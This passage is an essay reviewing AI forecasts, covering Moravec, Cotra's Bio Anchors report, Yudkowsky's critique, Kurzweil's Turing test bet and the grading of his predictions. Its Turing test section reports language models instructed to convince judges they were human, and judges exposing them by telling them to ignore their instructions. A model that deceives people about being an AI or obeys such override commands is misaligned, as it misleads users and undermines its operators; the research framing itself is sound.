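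Moravec had partly foreseen this difference in 1998, when he proposed to train robots on factory "supercomputers with 1,000 times the power" of their own. AI companies now do much the same, training a model once and then running many copies of it, but he underestimated how much computing power training would need. A factory machine with a thousand times his estimate of the brain's computing power would do 10^17 operations a second. It would take about six years to train GPT-4 and over 300 years to complete a training run of 10^27 operations.

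Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that Moravec "had no way of knowing" that AI would come to depend on an enormous separate training phase. That is a reasonable excuse for *Mind Children* (1988), but Moravec described such a phase ten years later. By his own account, Yudkowsky still expected in 1999 that an AI would learn while it was thinking.

### Cotra's report

Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, revised the comparison with the brain to focus on training AI in a 2020 report usually called "Bio Anchors". She wanted to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Alexander's earlier essay, *Biological Anchors*, gives her estimates as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

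Like Moravec, Cotra needed an estimate of the brain's speed. She used it to work out how large a neural network would have to be to do a brain's work, and then how much training a network of that size would need. Yudkowsky's essay puts her figures at 10^16 operations a second, 3 × 10^14 adjustable values in the network and 10^13 rounds of training. If one round takes as much computing as a brain does in a second, the total is:

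10^16 × 10^13 = 10^29 operations.

This is a million times what GPT-3 took. The total could be much larger if the AI must learn to carry out long plans. A network that completes sentences can learn from each word immediately, but one that manages a project might have to work for weeks before anyone could tell how well it had done. Cotra therefore made separate calculations for different lengths of task. If each round of learning covered a year of work, the same calculation would give about 3 × 10^36 operations.

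Cotra's other reference points ranged from the computing a brain does in one human lifetime, as in the calculation above, to all the computing done by animal brains during evolution, which is more than 10^40 operations. She weighted each by how plausible she found it. She then estimated when a developer could afford the necessary training, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms.

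Cotra's report filled the biggest gap in the older forecasts, which had compared a computer's speed with a brain's but left out the computation needed to train it. It also included a term for better software, which Kurzweil's formula lacked. But Cotra still assumed that she could use a figure from biology to estimate roughly how much computation the first such AI would need, and Yudkowsky attacked this assumption.

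### Yudkowsky's case against the method

Yudkowsky wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", as a conversation between himself and imaginary opponents, so he invented the lines he gives to "Moravec" and "OpenPhil".

In the essay, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they would need at each level of knowledge. The first is easy to plot on a graph, the second is hard to measure, and almost nothing is known about the third. As knowledge grows, the computing required falls, and human-level AI becomes possible when the rising supply of computing meets that requirement. The brain shows only how much computing evolution needed, using methods quite unlike an engineer's. Yudkowsky therefore thought that a more accurate figure for the brain's speed would not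 have fixed Moravec's forecast, because the brain's speed was the wrong quantity to estimate.

He illustrated the point with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive in the year computers could draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy differently, and he thought they would use computation just as differently.

The comparison with power consumption goes too far, because computation is a much better guide to what a neural network can do. More training compute has improved networks fairly predictably over many orders of magnitude, whereas more electricity does not by itself make a computer more capable. This does not make the brain's total computation the right target, since networks can improve steadily past that level without anything special happening there.

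Yudkowsky has an imaginary opponent object that his two criticisms of Cotra's estimate conflict. He had argued that the estimate was too high, because people would find methods that needed less computation than the one she assumed, but also that her method might not work at all, in which case the estimate could be too low. The opponent asks him to choose, and Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that". He then separates the two claims, saying that the biological estimate provides very little information about dates and that, on other grounds, he believes her dates are too late.

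He also suspected that if developers enlarged the GPT design to what Cotra considered brain size, its performance would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for "GPT-4". Models have improved a great deal since the real GPT-4 appeared, which counts against his guess. But developers also changed their methods, notably by letting models compute for longer before they answer, and nobody has trained the 2021 design at the size he was discussing.

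### What Moravec had predicted

In the essay's opening scene, Moravec says that *Mind Children* projects "strong AI" for about 2010. Several readers objected in the comments, including the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who wrote that Moravec had predicted only cheap human-level computing for the 2020s, which he thought researchers needed before the real work could start. Yudkowsky answered that Gwern was relying on the 1998 paper, and that Moravec might have revised his argument after ten more years.

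Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, thought that Yudkowsky had probably misread the 1988 book. He took its two hardware dates, 2010 for supercomputers and 2030 for personal computers, to mean that AI would transform the world between those years, with wide margins of error. Another reader cited a heading in the book, "Human equivalence in 40 years", as a prediction for 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, checked the text and found that the forty years referred to the computing power of a personal computer. Moravec seemed to expect machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years, by 2038.

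The quoted passages support Yudkowsky's critics. They put a supercomputer with the brain's speed before 2010 but give no date for a mind running on it. In 1978, Moravec had named 2010 as the year for truly smart machines, but he based that date on the pace of evolution, without using any figure for computing power.

The mistake does not damage Yudkowsky's argument about the three unknowns, but it weakens his claim that the trick "never works", because a forecast for the 2030s has not yet failed. One commenter, apparently Christiano, added that anyone who calls a method a failure should compare it with another. He thought forecasts based on the brain had done relatively well compared with other methods, and that Moravec's views looked more reasonable than those Yudkowsky held ten years later. Yudkowsky himself quoted a "teenaged futurist" who in 1999 had called 2020 the most realistic date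 for a self-improving AI to break away, and made clear that he was the teenager.

### How Cotra's dates have fared

It is too early to judge Cotra's median of 2052, but her assumptions can be checked, and by 2026 one of them had held up badly. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. Alexander wrote in 2026 that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", and that most current estimates ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s. These estimates are opinions and could move back to later dates.

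Alexander credits Cotra with getting the more surprising things right. AI improved mainly because companies built giant data centres, as she had expected, and she came fairly close on spending and the price of computing. Her choice of biological reference points also mattered less than her critics thought. The highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and her dates would barely have changed if she had used only one reference point, a brain-sized network that learns tasks lasting hours or days.

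Cotra was wrong about algorithms. Her main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained successive image-recognition programs until each matched AlexNet's 2012 performance. The best program of 2019 needed about 44 times less computing than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved roughly every 16 months. Cotra assumed that the requirement for transformative AI would halve more slowly, every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a well-defined test such as image recognition, but could not test improvements on a transformative model before one existed. She warned readers that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

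Later research showed that the measured rate of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the possible reductions in the computation it required, but large reductions were still possible at the frontier.

In 2025 John Crox compared Epoch's data with the assumptions in Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model. Davidson had added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The table uses the growth rates that Alexander reports from Crox's comparison. The figure of 2.8 is the expected total divided by the expected gain from algorithms. The last row shows how long growth at each combined rate would take to cover the twelve orders of magnitude that Alexander says the model had to cross.

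| | Expected in the forecasts | Epoch's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 2.8 times a year | 3.6 times a year |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times a year | 3.0 times a year |
| Combined growth | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year |
| Time to grow a trillionfold | 22 years | 12 years |

Correcting only the figure for growth in computing would cut the 22 years to 18, while correcting only the figure for algorithms would cut them to 13. These calculations do not reproduce Cotra's dates because they assume constant growth and she did not. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's full model, the result was 2030.

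That date depends on the model's other assumptions, including the one Yudkowsky attacked. Better growth rates cannot show that a brain-sized network, trained for long enough, would do everything a person does. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also complained that Cotra treated important quantities such as algorithmic efficiency as fixed values. If she had used a range for each, her model would have given more weight to very early dates.

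### Computing, algorithms and money

By Epoch's rates, more computing accounts for about 54% of the yearly gain and better algorithms for 46%, measured on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same. Better algorithms have therefore contributed nearly as much as hardware, which Moravec had claimed set the pace.

The forecasters of the 1990s also plotted only the price of computing, but companies can increase training compute by spending more or training for longer as well. The graphics cards compared in the previous section doubled in computing per dollar every two and a half years, which is growth of 1.3 times a year. At that rate, cheaper hardware explains only about an eighth of the combined yearly gain. With the sixteen-month doubling that Kurzweil gave in 2024, it explains a little over a fifth. Bigger budgets and longer training runs account for the rest of the growth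 in computing. Moravec had assumed that AI would have to wait for $1,000 machines, but companies spent more on computing instead.

Even the split between computing and algorithms depends on how one measures it. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman defended the attention that Moravec and Cotra had given to hardware. He pointed out that computing had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of people working on AI by only a few, so computing was more likely to be the source of most of the change. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, replied that a constant number of researchers still produces better algorithms every year. She asked whether the chatbots of the 1960s could compete with GPT-3 on any amount of hardware.

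Christiano compared Fritz, the chess program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern program. With modern software, a team in 1995 could have won using about a fiftieth of the computing Fritz used. With modern hardware and the old software, it could have won for less than a thousandth of the cost. By this measure, hardware looks far more important. But software looks far more important if the aim is to play at the 2015 standard, because the old programs could hardly reach it however fast they ran.

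Mark Xu, another commenter, explained why both results can be true. Each algorithm improves with extra computing only within a certain range, and beyond that range more computing helps little. A new algorithm may be only slightly better than the old one on a small computer but can keep improving on a large one. People who credit the later gains to hardware and people who credit them to the algorithm are therefore both right, because the gains required the extra computing and the old algorithm would have benefited little from it.

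Yudkowsky raised a similar difficulty for Cotra. If better algorithms only halve the computing required every two or three years, then the techniques of 2006 plus about fifty times more computing should have matched anything AI could do in 2021. He found this absurd. Cotra answered that her definition of the computing required in a given year assumed a large team of good researchers starting that year, with as much money as they liked and two to five years to work, so they could invent new methods along the way. This makes her claim more believable, but it also means that some of what her model counts as computing depends on people having new ideas.

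### Whether hardware drives progress or only permits it

If hardware drives progress, researchers who get faster machines will soon find good uses for them. Shulman described how more computing could lead to this by allowing more experiments and making computing-intensive methods more attractive to study. If hardware only permits progress, faster machines remove one obstacle, but researchers may still need years to find the idea behind the next advance.

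Some advances were held back by a lack of ideas and others by a lack of hardware. The Netflix contestants of 2007 had enough computing power to train 107 models but did not know how to make good use of a single large network. For GPT-3, the obstacle was hardware. At its record speed, Blue Gene/L, the fastest computer of 2005, would have needed about twelve years to do the 10^23 operations of GPT-3's training, so nobody could have trained the model then, even with full instructions. Summit, the fastest computer of 2018, would have needed less than ten days, and OpenAI released GPT-3 only two years after that.

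If ability followed closely from computing power, machines should have matched simple animals long ago. Bostrom believed they had, writing that the computers of the 1970s had the power of insects and "approximately insect-level intelligence". Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that if enough computing power made a mind easy to build, the supercomputers of his day should have done better at matching a spider's agility and vision. Neither man named a test that could be used on both an insect and a computer.

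Changes in the supply of computing are more informative, because they separate the effects of hardware from those of ideas. Shulman pointed to two changes that happened around 2005: chip makers could no longer make transistors faster by shrinking them without also making them run hotter, and graphics processors became usable for general calculation. He thought the effects of such changes, together with experiments that run old software on new machines, showed that hardware had contributed more to progress than software, though software had contributed too.

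A long shortage of AI chips would be a stronger test of whether hardware drives progress. Epoch's figure for algorithms comes from years in which researchers had 3.6 times more computing each year for experiments. If their computing stopped growing and algorithmic efficiency still tripled every year, that would suggest hardware had allowed progress but not driven it. If the gains in efficiency faded within a year or two, Moravec would have been right that hardware sets the pace, even though his estimate of the brain's computing power did not predict the date.

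## Has any machine reached human level by the forecasters' own tests?

By 2026, more computing power and better algorithms had produced very capable programs. Whether any of them counts as human-level AI depends on the test, and most of the forecasters left theirs vague. The exception was Kurzweil, who in 2002 bet money on the Turing test and drew up detailed rules for it.

### The terms of the bet

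The Long Now Foundation, an American organisation that promotes long-term thinking, administers public wagers about the future. In the first, *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Mitchell Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

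Kurzweil wrote the rules in consultation with Kapor. He explained in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) that Turing had not specified how long the questioning should last or how sophisticated the judges should be. Under the rules, a committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a neutral third member chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil by text message for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The judges may raise any subject, and the candidates may invent their life stories.

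At least two of the three judges must label the computer human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two foils.

The ranking is the harder condition. Suppose a computer imitates people so well that the judges can only guess, and that each judge labels the lowest-ranked candidate a machine. The computer then escapes last place with any one judge three times out of four. Its chance of fooling at least two judges is:

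3 × (3/4)² × (1/4) + (3/4)³ = 0.84.

However, across all possible combinations of rankings, it would meet the ranking condition only 56% of the time. Whenever it did, it would also have fooled at least two judges, so its overall chance of passing one trial is 56%.

A session consists of at least three such trials. The rules do not specify how many the computer must pass, so the committee's choice could decide the bet. With three trials, this perfect imitator would succeed 92% of the time if it had to pass only one, 59% if it had to pass two, and 18% if it had to pass all three.

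The last session will take place in 2029. Kurzweil or another committee member may call an earlier session if they find the money for it, but the foundation need not hold more than two before the last one.

### What a machine could learn from books

Kapor based his prediction on human experience. People have bodies, live in constant contact with their surroundings, and have feelings that shape what they can think. Kurzweil intended to educate his machine largely on scanned books and other texts. Kapor saw the problem in "what the computer does not know and cannot know". He argued that people learn mainly through experience and never write down most of what they learn this way. A machine that had only read about the world would therefore have gaps, and a smart judge could find them by asking how things look, smell and feel. Kapor could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT,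 the American college entrance test, or winning *Jeopardy!*, because he thought both relied on remembered facts.

Kapor also pointed to the history of AI, in which early programs that played checkers and proved geometry theorems raised hopes that later work repeatedly disappointed. In the 1980s investors funded "expert systems", programs meant to match specialists, and many of the companies failed. Kapor doubted that the mind was only information processing. Earlier generations had compared the brain to a telephone switchboard, and he expected the comparison with a computer to become outdated too.

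Kurzweil agreed that emotion was the hardest part of the test. He called responding appropriately to other people's feelings the most complex thing people do, but he thought engineers could copy this ability along with the brain's others. He accepted that an AI would need some kind of body but thought a virtual one would do. He argued that people can express any part of their thinking in writing, so a competent judge could probe all of it by text, and no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence could pass a properly designed test. He added that a machine that passed would soon go far beyond people, because it could read everything ever written and share what it learned instantly.

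### The American trials

People claimed that computers had passed the Turing test long before the deadline. One such claim, in 2014, was about a chatbot called Eugene Goostman. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking, posted a transcript and did not claim to have won his bet. He expected a long period of dubious claims.

The best evidence so far comes from the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who reported their first results in March 2025 and published the full study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in May 2026. Each judge used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes had to decide which was the person. The judges were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid participants from the research website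 Prolific. They played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

The researchers gave the language models one of two sets of instructions. In the minimal version, they told the model to convince the judge that it was human, and supplied the rules of the game and some recent news. In the "persona" version, they also told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

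They later repeated the experiment with 205 people from Prolific and a fifteen-minute limit, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) gives the results of these longer games. The table shows how often judges chose each machine as the human. Judges who could not tell the difference would choose the machine half the time.

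| Machine | Instructions | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 | Persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 17% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 convinced judges that it was the human, and the real person the machine, in 73% of its games overall. In earlier experiments with the same three-party design, judges had correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

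The effect of longer conversations is less clear. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are different models, so comparing their scores tells us little about the effect of the extra ten minutes. LLaMa's score among Prolific judges fell from 65% to 56%, but this drop could be due to chance. Even in the five-minute experiments, however, judges identified LLaMa as the machine more often in the longer games. If judges kept improving as conversations got longer, two hours might be enough for them to identify a machine that passes a fifteen-minute test.

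### A trial in Finnish

A newer trial removed the time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish in May 2026. They expected it to fail because there is much less Finnish than English text to learn from, and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. They gave the model the description of the experiment that the human players received and asked it to write its own prompt, adding only that its answers should be about as long as the other player's.

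Thirty-six people completed a game, each acting as a judge and a human respondent at the same time. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, though judges asked only about five questions on average. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges therefore did not do significantly better than chance, which was the standard the researchers had set in advance for the model to pass.

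A small experiment makes that standard easier to meet. Segersven and Henttonen subtracted wrong verdicts from right ones and divided by the total. The score was 0.03, where zero means guessing, but with only 36 judges the margin of error runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right roughly twice as often as they were wrong, so the result does not show that Finns cannot recognise the model.

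### Why the trials do not settle the bet

Neither trial followed the procedure that Kapor and Kurzweil had agreed on.

| | The bet | Jones and Bergen | Segersven and Henttonen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Three, whom the committee selects | Students and paid volunteers | Volunteers from a university's list |
| Candidates for each judge | Three people and one computer | One person and one computer | One person and one computer |
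| Time | Two hours with each candidate | 5 or 15 minutes with both together | 30 to 100 minutes, about five questions |
| To pass | The computer fools two judges and ranks level with or above two foils | Judges do no better than chance over many games | Judges do no better than chance over 36 games |

The choice of judges may matter as much as the length of the test. In the American trials, judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed nonsense or used known tricks to make a chatbot break its instructions, such as telling it to ignore them, but few tried either method. A committee that includes Kapor could look for judges who know such methods and would have two hours to use them.

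On the other hand, the trials used general-purpose models with a short set of instructions, whereas Kurzweil could enter a machine built for the test. The rules would probably allow the persona that helped GPT-4.5 so much, since they let every candidate invent a history and do not restrict how the computer is prepared.

The rule that judges and foils must not have machine-enhanced intelligence has also become awkward, because the rules count using an external computer as enhancement. Of the 66 people who signed up for the Finnish trial, 83% used language models at least monthly. A strict reading could therefore exclude most of the available people, though the committee would presumably ask judges and foils only to do without such help during the interviews.

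### Kapor's argument from experience

In the American trials, questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective at exposing a machine. Jones and Bergen suggested that the models had been trained on many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, and could easily imitate them. If so, people have written down more of their experience than Kapor supposed, or at least enough for a model to convince a stranger in a conversation of a few minutes.

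The Finnish judges did no better with such questions. In 14 exchanges they looked for signs that a respondent had a body and was in a physical place, and they were right half the time. They did somewhat better when they asked about memories, tastes and feelings, and worst when they relied on language. Many took slang and missing punctuation as proof of a human author, although the model could produce both.

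Kapor's argument held up better among rock climbers. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 trial in which a language model got the facts and slang of climbing right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Climbers know from experience how other climbers talk about these things, while a judge who asks a stranger about the wind has much less to compare the answer with. The American students may have done better than the Prolific judges for the same reason, since they shared a campus with the people they were questioning. The bet's committee could choose judges and foils who share a demanding occupation but do not know one another.

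### What passing measures

Results from short Turing tests count against Kurzweil's claim that no simple trick could pass. Telling GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona raised its score from 36% to 73% without improving its knowledge or reasoning. GPT-4o, with minimal instructions, did no better than ELIZA, a sixty-year-old program. Neither result would make sense if the scores measured intelligence.

Judges explained their verdicts by a witness's typing errors, word choice or conversational manner much more often than by its knowledge or reasoning. Some correctly identified the machine because it knew too much, a problem Kurzweil had foreseen in 2024. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concluded that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He said AI could already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, so "raw brainpower" was no longer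 the issue.

Kurzweil could fairly reply that five minutes of small talk is not the properly designed test he had in mind, since he had committed himself to two-hour interviews more than twenty years earlier. But he cannot call a test badly designed just because a shallow program passes it, or his claim would be true by definition. The bet avoids this problem by fixing the rules in advance. If a machine passes under those rules and still cannot do much of what people do, Kurzweil will win the bet, but his argument for the test will have failed.

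### Stricter standards than conversation

Some of the forecasts require far more than a convincing conversation. In the trials, the machines competed with students and volunteers only at seeming human. Bostrom's superintelligence would have to outdo the best people in practically every field, including social skills, so answering questions better than most people would meet only part of his standard.

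The results on social skill are mixed. With minimal instructions, GPT-4.5 could not work out how to seem human, and Bergen said the models might lack "the ability to figure out what it would take". A year later, ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own part in Finnish, and judges could not reliably identify it. This suggests progress, though one small trial in another language is not directly comparable.

Moravec's standard adds physical abilities, such as crossing a cluttered room or using a tool, that text messages cannot test. Kurzweil's broadest version of the 2029 prediction, an AI that can do everything people do, would require these abilities too, although his bet does not.

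People now usually call human-level AI "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), and they disagree about what it requires and whether it exists. Four scholars from philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science discuss the question in a Comment in *Nature*. In an article about the Comment for the University of California, Johnson writes, "that future is here", and mentions the GPT-4.5 result as background to the discussion.

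Others want to replace the test. In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" to find out whether anyone had achieved AGI. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an August 2026 article in *Science* argued that researchers should stop asking whether a system can imitate, match or replace a human. It argued that they had largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, but that the test's focus on human-like intelligence still shaped how people thought about AGI and superintelligence. If researchers followed this advice, the old forecasts would be harder to grade, since nearly all of them predict when machines will match or surpass people.

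### The odds on 2029

Kurzweil still expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029 and thinks the prediction may be conservative, according to La Nación's May 2026 report *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*.

In September 2025, the 524 people who had answered Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question about Kurzweil's bet, put his chance of winning at 85%. That looks high given the calculation that even a perfect imitator would pass a single trial only 56% of the time. The forecasters may have expected the committee to require only one pass, or expected a machine to seem more human than the human foils, as GPT-4.5 did in short conversations.

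Forecasters were less confident about a test with a stricter description. In February 2025, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* was December 2028. By September it had moved to April 2029, and the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to December 2033. This implies only a little over a 50% chance that an AI will pass before 2030. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap between 85% and roughly 50% may reflect differences between the forecasters as well as between the tests.

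The Metaculus forecasts for other tests varied even more widely. In September 2025, forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only a 12% chance that, before 2030, an AI told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months would succeed. Many people could not do this either, so failing would not prove that a machine was below human level. But the task requires months of practical decisions, which no Turing test covers. Forecasters thought a machine was much less likely to manage it by Kurzweil's date than to pass the Turing test he had bet on.

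## How Kurzweil's forecasts were graded

Most of Kurzweil's predictions, unlike his bet with Kapor, had no agreed grading rules. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in the present tense, covering schools, wars and medicine as well as computers. People began grading these descriptions after 2009, and their scores for the 2009 predictions alone range from 30% to 94% correct.

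### Kurzweil's own marks

Kurzweil gave his own predictions the highest score. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. The science journalist John Rennie reported Kurzweil's reply in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. Kurzweil said that the book contained 108 predictions and that it was unfair to pick out seven. He rated 89 of them entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years, for a total of 102 out of 108, or 94%. Of the other six, he considered three partly correct, two about ten years early and one wrong.

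Later that year, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He now rated 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and three wrong. He counted the first two groups as right, for a score of 127 out of 147, or 86%. The total had grown by 39, presumably because he had divided the text more finely. The number he counted as right rose by 25 and the number partly correct by 14, while the number wrong did not change.

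His explanations show how he reached these totals. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and marked this correct partly because people carried phones in their pockets. One of his examples was a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and marked this correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. Another prediction was that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He rated this essentially correct, counting the printer on the desk and noting that newer chips contained several processors each.

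Kurzweil also revised a claim about chips without changing the grade he gave it. He had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009. In his reply to Anissimov, he wrote that "many if not most" semiconductors were already three-dimensional. Rennie found they were a niche product and cited a market forecast that by 2015 they would make up about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest. In the full review, Kurzweil applied the word "most" only to image sensors and tiny mechanical devices. He quoted a similar forecast of 6% of the overall market by 2015, but still maintained that the prediction was not false.

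### The volunteers' marks

Stuart Armstrong, who studied predictions about AI, wanted people other than Kurzweil to grade the 2009 predictions. He divided them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false (Armstrong 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil*). According to his notes on the method, also titled *Assessing Kurzweil*, he recruited the volunteers on Reddit and on Less Wrong, a discussion site for people interested in rationality and AI. Eighteen people volunteered and nine took part, each rating the statements in a different random order.

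Of their ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, whom Malo Bourgon recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". The following year Armstrong and colleagues used the book's predictions as one of five case studies in their paper on famous AI predictions.

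Armstrong repeated the exercise for the chapter on 2019, which he divided into 105 statements. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told the volunteers to judge the predictions against the world as it was in 2019, ignoring the effects of the pandemic and how difficult each prediction was. Thirty-four people gave 3,078 ratings. Armstrong reported in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) that the results were considerably worse than for 2009, with 12% of ratings true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

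The lowest score comes from *Futurist predictions* (2022), by the programmer Dan Luu. He graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions because the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited it in support of the 86% figure. Luu required each prediction to be true as written and left out those he found too vague to judge. Four of the remaining 59 passed. Counting three borderline cases as correct brought the score to seven out of 62.

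| Who marked | What they marked | Right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | Predictions for 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |
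| Luu | 59 predictions for dates up to 2019 | 7% | – | 93% |

In the table, "essentially correct" and "weakly true" count as right, and "weakly false" counts as wrong. Kurzweil's two predictions that were ten years early also count as wrong.

Luu also doubted the volunteers' figures. For 2009 he counted only 506 ratings, about as many as three people would give if they rated every statement. For 2019 he objected that Armstrong had added up all the votes, which does not show what share of the predictions came true. When Luu instead averaged the votes on each statement, only three of the 105 rounded to "true".

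Luu's objection to the 2009 survey is a good one, but his alternative for 2019, averaging the ratings, pulls any statement on which people disagree towards the middle of the scale. This reduces the number of both clear failures and clear successes. Only 32 of the 105 statements had averages that rounded to "false", although more than half the votes were for "false". Luu also worried that volunteers had skipped statements. But 24 of the 34 marked all 105, supplying about four-fifths of the ratings, and Armstrong found that leaving out the four people who had skipped around made no noticeable difference. The 2019 survey is therefore the best of these scorecards, although its volunteers came mostly from one online community.

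### Whether the AI predictions did better

Individual results are more useful than the totals for judging Kurzweil as a forecaster of AI. The 34 volunteers agreed unanimously on five statements, all about virtual reality, and rated them all false. Kurzweil had expected phone calls in 2019 to include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, and people to be unable to tell whether someone was physically present. He had also expected artificial touch to be widely available and fully convincing, and people to use it for medical examinations and for sex, sometimes when their partner was nearby. These statements depend on much the same technology, so a single mistaken expectation led to several of the false ratings.

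The two predictions with the best scores were about society. On a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), the volunteers gave an average of 1.3 to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue. They gave 1.4 to the prediction that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while privacy remained a major political problem because databases recorded almost everything they did. Armstrong thought the second was far from obvious in 1999.

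Kurzweil's predictions about language software did better than those about virtual reality, at least by Luu's strict standard. Three of the predictions that Luu passed and gave reasons for were about speech or language, though he passed them grudgingly. People could give spoken commands to a computer in 2009, but Luu said the commands worked poorly. By 2019 deaf people could use glasses that turned speech into text, a prediction he combined with a safe one about hearing implants. Translation programs were also much better in 2019 than in 1999, though he thought "much higher quality" was almost meaningless as a standard.

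A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 was more impressed. He thought Kurzweil had usually overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had predicted software much better. Carbon-nanotube chips had not appeared, but speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had become good enough for ordinary use within the previous few years. The commenter doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted this from the progress of language programs at the time. Kurzweil's clearest success was his prediction in the 1980s that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, which Deep Blue did in 1997.

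Kurzweil expected people to have largely stopped using keyboards by 2019, and Luu marked that false. Another reader searched the 34 volunteers' ratings statistically for a common factor separating good predictions from bad ones, but the strongest factor explained only 14% of the variation. Kurzweil was better at predicting what language software could do than how quickly people would change their habits, but this is a pattern in a few examples, not a measured difference between AI predictions and the rest.

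Kurzweil's predictions about computing power are harder to grade than they look. *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong* points out that the book gives two different prices for the brain-equivalent computer of 2019. The prediction failed by a raw count of operations per second, but Luu refused to grade it because he thought that count was a meaningless measure of a computer.

### How the marking rules change the score

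Before the first survey, Armstrong marked ten randomly chosen paragraphs himself. He found five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. One reader marked the same ten and credited Kurzweil with one or two. The reader explained that he had required every part of a prediction to be basically right, while Armstrong had accepted a prediction as weakly true if most of it was right. He added that Kurzweil would score higher if each sentence counted separately.

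Two of Kurzweil's predictions show how much such rules matter. For 2009 he predicted that people would commonly use telephones that translate speech from one language into another. For 2019 he predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use. (Genetic algorithms are programs that improve solutions by imitating natural selection.)

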